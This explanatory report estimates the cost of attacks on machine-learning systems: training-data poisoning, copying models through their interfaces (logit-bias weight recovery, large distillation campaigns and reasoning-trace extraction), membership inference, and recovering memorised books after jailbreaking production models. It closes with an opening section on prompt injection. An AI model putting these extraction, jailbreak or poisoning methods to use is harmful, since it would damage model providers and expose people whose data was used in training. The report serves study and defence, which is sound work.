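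Vassilev and colleagues list three documented poisoning attacks, all on systems that keep learning. One is the campaign against Gmail's spam filter. Another targeted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. In the third, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

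All three systems took in new data from outsiders after release, so the attackers didn't have to get past a web crawler or wait for a new model. Tay's users could see the effect in its replies within hours. The hypothetical e-mail company's spam filter is exposed in the same way.

None of the three cases involved a dataset collected from the web, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on one. Some activists are now attempting one. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that they want to make the models useless by corrupting their training data. This is availability poisoning, which usually takes far more data than a backdoor but needs no trigger.

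## What does it cost to copy a model through its interface?

Extraction can mean recovering a model's weights or training another model to do the same work. In 2024 researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, but their method can't recover the other layers. Training another model to copy abilities works on the largest models, but at the scale Anthropic has reported, the queries alone would probably cost hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of dollars at list prices.

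### Recovering the weights

Before it picks the next token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its final layer turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector with h entries, W is a weight matrix with one row per token, and z is the list of scores. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. The model's width, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

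Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited that difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In a toy model with a width of 2 and three tokens, suppose the third token's score is always the sum of the other two. One prompt gives the scores (2, 1, 3), another gives (1, 3, 4), and a third gives (4, 7, 11), which is the first list plus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width is 2.

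For a real model, the attacker sends n different prompts and arranges the score lists as the columns of a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where H contains the hidden vectors, the rank of Q (the number of lists that aren't combinations of the others) can't exceed the model's width, h. With enough varied prompts, the rank reaches h. Rounding errors distort the count, so the researchers computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. They found the width of five out of six open models to within one.

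The same calculation recovers the final layer W only as WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Because (WG)(G⁻¹g(p)) = W g(p), a model with final layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹g(p) would produce exactly the same scores, so no number of queries can determine G.

Commercial interfaces didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens so that they appear in the top five with a reference token. Subtracting B and the reference token's log probability from a boosted token's log probability gives the difference between their original scores. Each query reveals four scores relative to the reference token's. In this basic form, the attack takes 1,024 × 50,000 / 4 = 12.8 million queries for a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary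 of 50,000 tokens.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. The researchers estimated the cost of recovering the GPT-3.5 layers but didn't recover them, because they didn't want to put those weights at risk. The attack on ada used up to 20 million queries and cost $4. The same number of queries would have cost $48,000 at the price of the image-labelling service in the section on evasion, so query counts are a poor guide to cost across different services.

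These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues disclosed it. One remedy the researchers proposed was to refuse any request that both uses a bias and asks for probabilities, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the probabilities doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can still raise a token's bias until that token becomes the output. The researchers' best version without probabilities took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

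The final layer also holds only a small share of a model's weights. In the Llama model with 65 billion weights, it would hold about 262 million (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it beyond what the width suggests about a model's total size. They also saw no obvious way to extract the next layer, because the rest of the network isn't linear. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

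### Reproducing abilities

A competitor usually wants a model that does the same work, whatever its weights are. Zhao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Query.** The attacker assembles prompts that exercise the abilities they want, such as fixing faults in code.
2. **Collect.** The attacker sends the prompts to the target and records each prompt x with its answer y.
3. **Train.** The attacker adjusts a second model, the student, to minimise its total loss over all the pairs. For text, the loss is usually the sum of −ln q over the tokens of y, where q is the probability the student gave to each token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the target wrote.

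This is distillation, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It needs only text, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it. (The survey also counts the recovery of training text and the theft of prompts as extraction, but those attacks don't copy the model.)

Copying a narrow model this way can be cheap. One example is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. According to *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), the queries cost about $88 for copying OpenAI's embedding model and $68 for Cohere's, and the whole job cost under $300.

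A general model has far more to copy, and its final answers leave out much of what a student model could learn from. Current models write a reasoning trace, a record of their working, before they answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries. Providers therefore hide the traces, and much of the recent contest between distillers and providers has been over them.

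### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total was over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

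Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Switching targets costs a distiller little, because it can reuse its prompts and collection software.

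In September, Anthropic published a longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names seven laboratories. Its figure of 151 million exchanges covers only Alibaba. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
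| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the results. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

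The number of exchanges does not equal the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as the output of their own models, and kept copies for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Its customers supplied the prompts for free, and any who paid Moonshot also covered part of the cost of using Claude.

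A laboratory can also buy the data ready-made. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, apparently to collect what its users sent and received.

Anthropic's interface returns a reference to Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek carried that reference into a new session and had Claude turn it back into text. Another laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

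### The government advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say the companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

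Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions.

None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba, also accused, did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US claims as "groundless and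 legally unsound".

Outside researchers disagree more about how much distillation matters than about whether it happens. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, found strong evidence that Chinese companies extract abilities from American models, but called distillation far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting anything. The exchange counts can't settle this because they measure what the laboratories took, not how much it improved their models.

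### An estimated query bill

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, and doesn't say what the laboratories paid. A bill therefore has to start from assumptions. Suppose a typical exchange has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million out. One exchange then costs

1,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.055.

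Agents working on long tasks resend their earlier steps with each request, so their prompts are much longer. An exchange with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.15.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Estimate, short prompts | Estimate, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | $8,000 | $23,000 |
| All three laboratories, disclosed in February | 16 million | $0.9 million | $2.4 million |
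| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $8.3 million | $23 million |

On the same assumptions, the unnamed laboratory would have paid about $660 to test 12,000 techniques with short prompts, a small fixed cost for a method it could then use millions of times.

The laboratories may have paid much less than list price. Shared subscriptions are cheaper for heavy users, providers often discount repeated text, and Anthropic reports that the proxy services use stolen cards and credentials, so someone else pays. The proxies' margins, replacement accounts, blocked requests and the engineers who run the operation add to the total.

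Training the student may cost less than the queries. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 151 million answers contain about 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a student that uses 30 billion weights for each token would need about 5 × 10²² operations. An H100 processor running at 400 trillion operations a second would take about 38,000 hours, which would cost about $75,000 at $2 an hour. This estimate covers one pass through the data and assumes that the attacker already has a capable model to train. Alibaba has one, but a small company would have to build one or start from a published model.

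Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Alibaba's estimated bill is at most 8% to 23% of that, but more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Based on the estimates for Alibaba, data from a large campaign could cost more than the training.

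In one respect, the comparison makes extraction look like a better deal than it is, because the distiller's money buys only a partial copy of the model the developer paid for. Anthropic's own experiments still found large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But each new version of the target makes the old data less valuable, so a distiller who falls behind has to keep paying.

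### Defences that raise the price

Providers can make useful answers harder to get, make each answer less useful for training, or close the accounts used to collect them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to protect their models' reasoning from being copied. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before the reasoning, a common way of getting the model to reveal it. OpenAI's API discards the reasoning if somebody edits an earlier message, and a classifier checks whether the model is leaking its reasoning through requests to outside tools.

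OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, whose operators gained access to protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption.

In OpenAI's internal tests, O'Shei reports, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about two per success on the first model and 500 on the second. But attempts on a real service aren't independent. A distiller needs only one reliable technique and can search for it, as the unnamed laboratory did.

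In October, Anthropic reported that early evidence suggests its measures against distillation cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

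If distillers kept spending the same amount, these cuts would multiply the price of each useful exchange by 10 to 100. Collecting as much as Alibaba did would then cost $83 million to $830 million with short prompts, comparable to the cost of developing a large model. The true increase is probably smaller, because some distillers will have responded by sending fewer requests or buying transcripts elsewhere. The estimate also comes from the company that built the defences and covers only the campaigns it has detected.

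Measures against copying also affect honest customers. EconoTimes reports that some developers had to update their software and that Anthropic's classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for certain blocked requests, which raises expenses for distillers and for anyone blocked by mistake. O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning at all, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and use them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

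*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that examines 1,500 queries at a time, because a single distillation prompt can look like any other request. The detector converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning. It adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within a batch of normal traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. The result is near zero if both batches come from the same mix of queries. The detector raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold set on normal traffic alone, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

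| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

To lower the share of useful queries to 5%, a distiller has to send 19 ordinary queries for each useful one. This would raise the estimated price of a useful short exchange from $0.055 to about $1.10, and the detector would still flag more than half the batches. A proxy service avoids this expense because its other customers provide and pay for the ordinary traffic. Attack queries based on Wikipedia text were harder to detect at low shares because they resembled the normal queries.

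Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's staff switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Defending one model may therefore do little to make an ability harder to obtain while a comparable model is easier to copy. This is one reason the US agencies want providers to share what they know about copying campaigns.

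### Do defences hold across attacks?

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but whether that works depends on how the distiller trains the student model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences and six extraction attacks, keeping the models, data and number of queries the same within each comparison. Some of the attacks train the student directly on the target model's answers. Others also have the student write its own answers and train it to prefer the target's.

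The defences have four different aims:

- to detect suspicious queries;
- to alter answers so that students learn less from them;
- to hide a signal in the answers that a student will inherit, so that the owner can later prove the copying;
- to test whether a finished model descends from the owner's.

Defences worked better against some attacks than others, so a provider can't assume that a defence tested against one form of distillation will work against the rest. The attacks also ranked differently depending on whether they were judged by the student model's ability at tasks or by how closely it imitated the target.

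Liu and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by paraphrasing the answers, or translating them from English into French and back, before training. Weakening the hidden signal this way could also make the student less capable and less like the target, so an attacker who wants to destroy the evidence may have to accept a worse copy and pay for the rewriting.

Most of these tests used 1,000 queries, and the largest used 10,000. Alibaba sent more than that every ten minutes on average. Extra queries weakened the defence that distorted mathematics answers, so a defence that works against 1,000 queries may also fail against a distiller who can send millions.

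## What does it cost to find out what a model was trained on?

An outsider can sometimes recover memorised text from a language model for a few dollars, if any text will do. It is much harder to find out whether a particular document was in the training data. The strongest tests require the attacker to train other models for comparison. Even these tests miss most documents that the model saw only once, unless the attacker accepts many false alarms.

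### What the attacker learns

The table orders inference attacks by how much they reveal, from a yes-or-no answer to the training text itself. The examples come from the hypothetical e-mail service.

| Attack | Example | What the attacker needs to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this letter in the training data? | The letter |
| Attribute inference | Which illness does this customer mention? | The rest of the customer's record |
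| Property inference | What share of the customers write in Spanish? | Similar messages in known proportions |
| Verbatim recovery | What did a customer's message say? | Sometimes nothing, often the opening words |

Revealing that a person's record was in the training data can be damaging by itself. If a clinic trains a model only on its own patients' records, anyone in the training data was a patient there.

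In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compares the attacker's success with that of a guess from general statistics. Without that comparison, a model might seem to leak the fact that a customer has diabetes when it has only learned that people who take insulin usually have the disease.

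In property inference, the attacker typically trains comparison models on datasets that differ in how common a trait is, then checks which model the target most resembles. The result describes the customers as a group, so it may harm the company more than any individual customer. Most measurements on language models cover membership and verbatim recovery rather than attributes or properties.

### The likelihood-ratio test

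Suppose an attacker has a private letter and measures the assistant's loss on it, which is low when the model predicts the text well. A low loss could mean that the assistant trained on the letter, or only that the letter is full of stock phrases. To tell these apart, the attacker works out what the loss would be in each case:

1. Draw many training sets at random from a large collection of similar messages that includes the letter, so that about half the sets contain it.
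2. Train a comparison model on each set.
3. Measure each comparison model's loss on the letter. Fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it, and another to the losses of the rest.
4. Measure the target's loss, ℓ, and calculate how probable it is under each distribution.

The score is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

For example, the comparison models' losses might average 2.40 with the letter and 2.50 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.42, then

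Λ = exp(−0.02² / 0.005) / exp(−0.08² / 0.005) = 0.92 / 0.28 = 3.3.

The target's loss on the letter is 3.3 times as probable if the letter was in the training data as if it wasn't. That alone doesn't make membership likely. If only one such letter in a hundred was in the training data, the odds of membership rise from 1:99 to 3.3:99, a probability of about 3%.

This is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which dates from 2022. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the letter and measures how unusual the target's loss on the letter is compared with theirs. The attacker can then test new letters without training more models.

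### Why the comparison models dominate the cost

Measuring the target's loss takes one pass through the model, which costs a fraction of a cent. Training the comparison models costs far more. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the LiRA attack on language models with up to 1 billion weights. They trained more than 4,000 models in all and used 128 in each attack.

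They don't give a price, but it can be estimated from the computing costs assumed earlier for training a distilled model. The last row is for a hypothetical larger model.

| Target model | Training text | One comparison model | 128 comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million weights | 2.8 billion tokens | $3 | $420 |
| 1 billion weights | 20 billion tokens | $170 | $22,000 |
| 30 billion weights | 10 trillion tokens | $2.5 million | $320 million |

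This cost is almost entirely fixed. The same 128 models can test every record in the collection their training data came from (14 million texts in the first row), but an attacker who wants to check only one letter still has to pay the whole amount.

Using fewer comparison models saves money but makes the test less accurate. Hayes and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Going from one model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%.

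Hayes and colleagues drew the training data for the target and comparison models from the same collection and gave all the models the same design. An outsider faces an obstacle besides money, because outsiders rarely know what data a commercial developer used or how it trained the model.

### False alarms and base rates

A membership test flags a record when the record's score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a test with a fairly good AUC may still be useless at the strict threshold an accusation requires.

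Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and somebody uses it on 100,000 letters.

| Share of letters in the training data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged letter is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 500 of 50,000 | 50 of 50,000 | 500 / 550 = 91% |
| One in a hundred | 10 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 10 / 109 = 9% |

If a share s of the candidates are members, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged candidate is a member is st / (st + (1 − s)f). Someone with good reason to suspect that a letter was in the training data may be close to the first row, while someone who tests letters at random is more likely to be in the second row or worse. In both cases the test misses 99% of the members.

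### Do membership tests work on large language models?

Researchers have disagreed about this for years, partly because many early tests were flawed. Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they took members (texts in the training data) from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. A test could then do well just by recognising newer topics. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers beat the published attacks on such data without using the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared members and non-members from the same source and found that the attacks mostly did little better than chance.

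These results could mean that the attacks were too weak, because they avoided the heavy computation that comparison models require, or that the models leaked too little for any attack to detect. Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at scale to find out which. It clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model they trained in the usual way, with one pass through a suitable amount of text. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model, which had 1 billion.

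Repetition made the attack much stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on about 524,000 texts, the attack's AUC was 0.604 after one pass through the data, 0.944 after three, and close to 1 after 13. Large developers usually make only one or a few passes through most of their data, but they may repeat a small, valuable dataset more often.

#### The coin-toss experiment

Banaei and colleagues re-ran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions, so it was a nearly ideal comparison.

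In the main group of 4,832 pairs, the model saw each inserted document once. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure leaves a measurable trace. But the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Banaei and colleagues worked out what this means for an accusation:

| Share of candidates in the training data | Chance that a flagged document is a member |
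|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

Adjusting the scores for random variation between tokens raised the share caught to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, but this requires similar documents that the model is known not to have seen. Short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were much easier to detect than scientific papers.

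Multiple copies also helped. For scientific papers, the share caught at the same false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

The test was far better at detecting a whole collection. With 13 matched pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. A publisher could therefore have a good case about its archive without being able to prove that the developer used any particular article.

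The publisher would have to choose the comparison texts carefully, because training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting others. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had seen, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

#### Cheaper tests

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best attack that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68 and was one of the simplest. It divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after ordinary file compression, which corrects for repetitive writing, and it needs no comparison models. School mathematics problems were much easier to detect than web pages. Using members and non-members that didn't match shifted the attacks' AUCs by as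 much as 0.42.

The table compares the accuracy of these tests with the estimated cost of training their comparison models.

| Test | Target | Training cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, 128 comparison models | 140 million weights | $420 | 0.683 |
| Hayes and colleagues, 128 comparison models | 1 billion weights | $22,000 | 0.553 |
| Banaei and colleagues, one model retrained from the public recipe | 1 billion weights | $420 | 0.745 |
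| Banaei and colleagues, the published model from before the late stage | 1 billion weights | None | 0.603 |
| Banaei and colleagues, best test without a comparison model | 1 billion weights | None | 0.566 |
| Shi and colleagues, best test without a comparison model | 1 to 32 billion weights | None | 0.68 |

The retrained model gives a good result for $420 because the attacker starts from a published version of the target and repeats only the last 50 billion tokens of training. Repeating the earlier 4 trillion tokens would cost about $33,000 at the same rates. The attacker also needs the developer's exact data, which OLMo's developers publish but most commercial developers don't. The two results without comparison models probably differ because Shi and colleagues didn't match their texts by difficulty.

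Fine-tuned models are easier targets. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset, it identified 19.8% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that runs each text once through the fine-tuned model and once through the original. If the e-mail company fine-tuned a public model on its customers' messages, an attacker could download the original for the comparison.

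All these tests use the probability that the target model assigns to each token of the text. Liu and colleagues report that the GPT-5 and Claude interfaces don't return these probabilities, so an outsider can't run the tests on them as described, whatever the budget.

### Recovering memorised text

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of memorised passages from an early version of ChatGPT for about $200 in queries, or at most about ten cents a passage. They did not target particular passages, and they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used for training.

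In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract particular books from four commercial models, all since superseded. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, supplying only a sentence or two from the beginning of each book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first and needed a jailbreak, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

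The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last column is based on an assumed length of 80,000 words, which follows from their figures.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Queries | Cost | Cost per 1,000 words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | $1.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | $0.04 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | $0.15 |
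| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | $0.43 |

These prices leave out the initial jailbreak, which took 258 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Ahmed and colleagues call these attempts cheap. The prices also leave out the trial runs they used to find good settings for each model. Because those settings differed, the results don't show which model memorised most.

The book was also an unusually good target. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised by another model, yet most of their runs recovered 10% or less of the text. They spent $42.36 to recover about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, or roughly $11 per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 produced no passage from that book long enough to count. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed on every model.

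Anyone who only wants to read the book can buy a copy for less than the run on Claude cost. The results matter more in copyright disputes, where a rights holder may want evidence that a model contains the work.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models can reproduce predictable text they never trained on, so a verbatim match isn't always proof of memorisation. It proposes comparing a passage with similar text from outside the training data, and counting the passage as memorised only if the model is more likely to generate it than the comparison text. Proving a leak therefore takes more work, because the investigator has to find and test the comparison texts.

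Text that appears many times in the training data is much easier to recover. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave the open model Comma the first half of a 100-token passage and checked whether it produced the second half. It did so in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times, though only 26 passages occurred that often. Famous books and standard licences, which circulate in many copies, are therefore likely to be easier to recover than a private letter that may occur only once.

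### Any memorised text or one chosen text

Liu and colleagues measure the risk of verbatim recovery by the number of queries it takes. For passages of a given length, an interface reaches security level b if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to recover any particular protected passage, even the easiest.

The estimate of b assumes an attacker who knows the whole text, supplies everything before the passage and chooses the best settings for each token. If the correct token is the model's r-th choice, this attacker's chance of getting it is at most 1/r. Suppose a passage has three tokens, which are the model's first, fourth and second choices. The chance of getting all three is at most 1 / (1 × 4 × 2), or one in eight. The attacker then needs at least eight queries on average, so b is 3. A real attacker would usually need more because they wouldn't already know the text.

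An attacker who will accept any passage has much better odds. With M protected passages, the guaranteed level falls from b to b − log₂M. If b is 30, recovering a chosen passage takes at least a billion queries on average. But with a million such passages, the guaranteed minimum for an attacker who will accept any of them is only about 1,000 queries. The actual number may be much higher, since most passages are harder to recover than the easiest one.

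Liu and colleagues tested their measure on open models. Further training can make recovery much harder. For one model with 8 billion weights, instruction training combined with training against verbatim copying reduced the share of book passages recoverable at b = 32 from 20% to 0.4%.

A successful membership test doesn't mean the attacker can recover the text. Membership tests detect texts that training made more probable, but an attacker can recover a text verbatim only if it is highly probable in absolute terms. Training can make a rare text a thousand times more probable and still leave the model very unlikely to output it. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues warn that differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record during training, doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce its training text.

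Hayes and colleagues found that text can be much easier to identify as training data than to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even for the text among those 713 that was easiest to extract, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Those attempts would cost about $345 at the token prices assumed earlier for Claude. The attacker would also have to recognise the right answer among the 230,000 outputs, which is very difficult without already knowing the text.

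An attacker looking for one customer's message in the e-mail assistant would face the same problem. The message probably occurs only once in the training data, and the attacker may not know how it begins. If the assistant can also look up old mail in a database, attacking the database may be easier, as described earlier. Nasr and colleagues paid only cents per passage, but they couldn't choose whose text they got.

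## What does a prompt injection cost?

Anyone can write a prompt injection in minutes, and sending it may cost nothing. Finding wording that works on a well-defended model is the expensive part. In tests from 2026, an automated search cost an average of $0.88 per success against an unprotected open model and $34.90 against a hardened version of it. Counting the searches that failed raises the estimates to about $7 and $1,300.

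### One sequence of tokens

Chat software stores a conversation as separate messages with roles, such as "system", "user" and "tool". Before running the model, it joins them into one string with special markers between them. Chen, Peng and colleagues explain in *SecPO* (2026) that well-written software stops untrusted text from producing a real marker, so a stranger's e-mail can't become a user message.

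But the markers only indicate where each part came from. The model still calculates one probability from everything together:

P(next token | s, u, d)

Here, s is the system prompt, u is the user's request, and d is the retrieved data. The calculation doesn't prevent words in d from having an effect that the developer meant only s and u to have.

Developers have partly succeeded in training models to give some roles more weight than others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites evidence that models internally represent injected text as user text when it imitates a user's style, even between the markers for a tool's output. This confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed.

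In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and user input apart. A language model makes no such distinction, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

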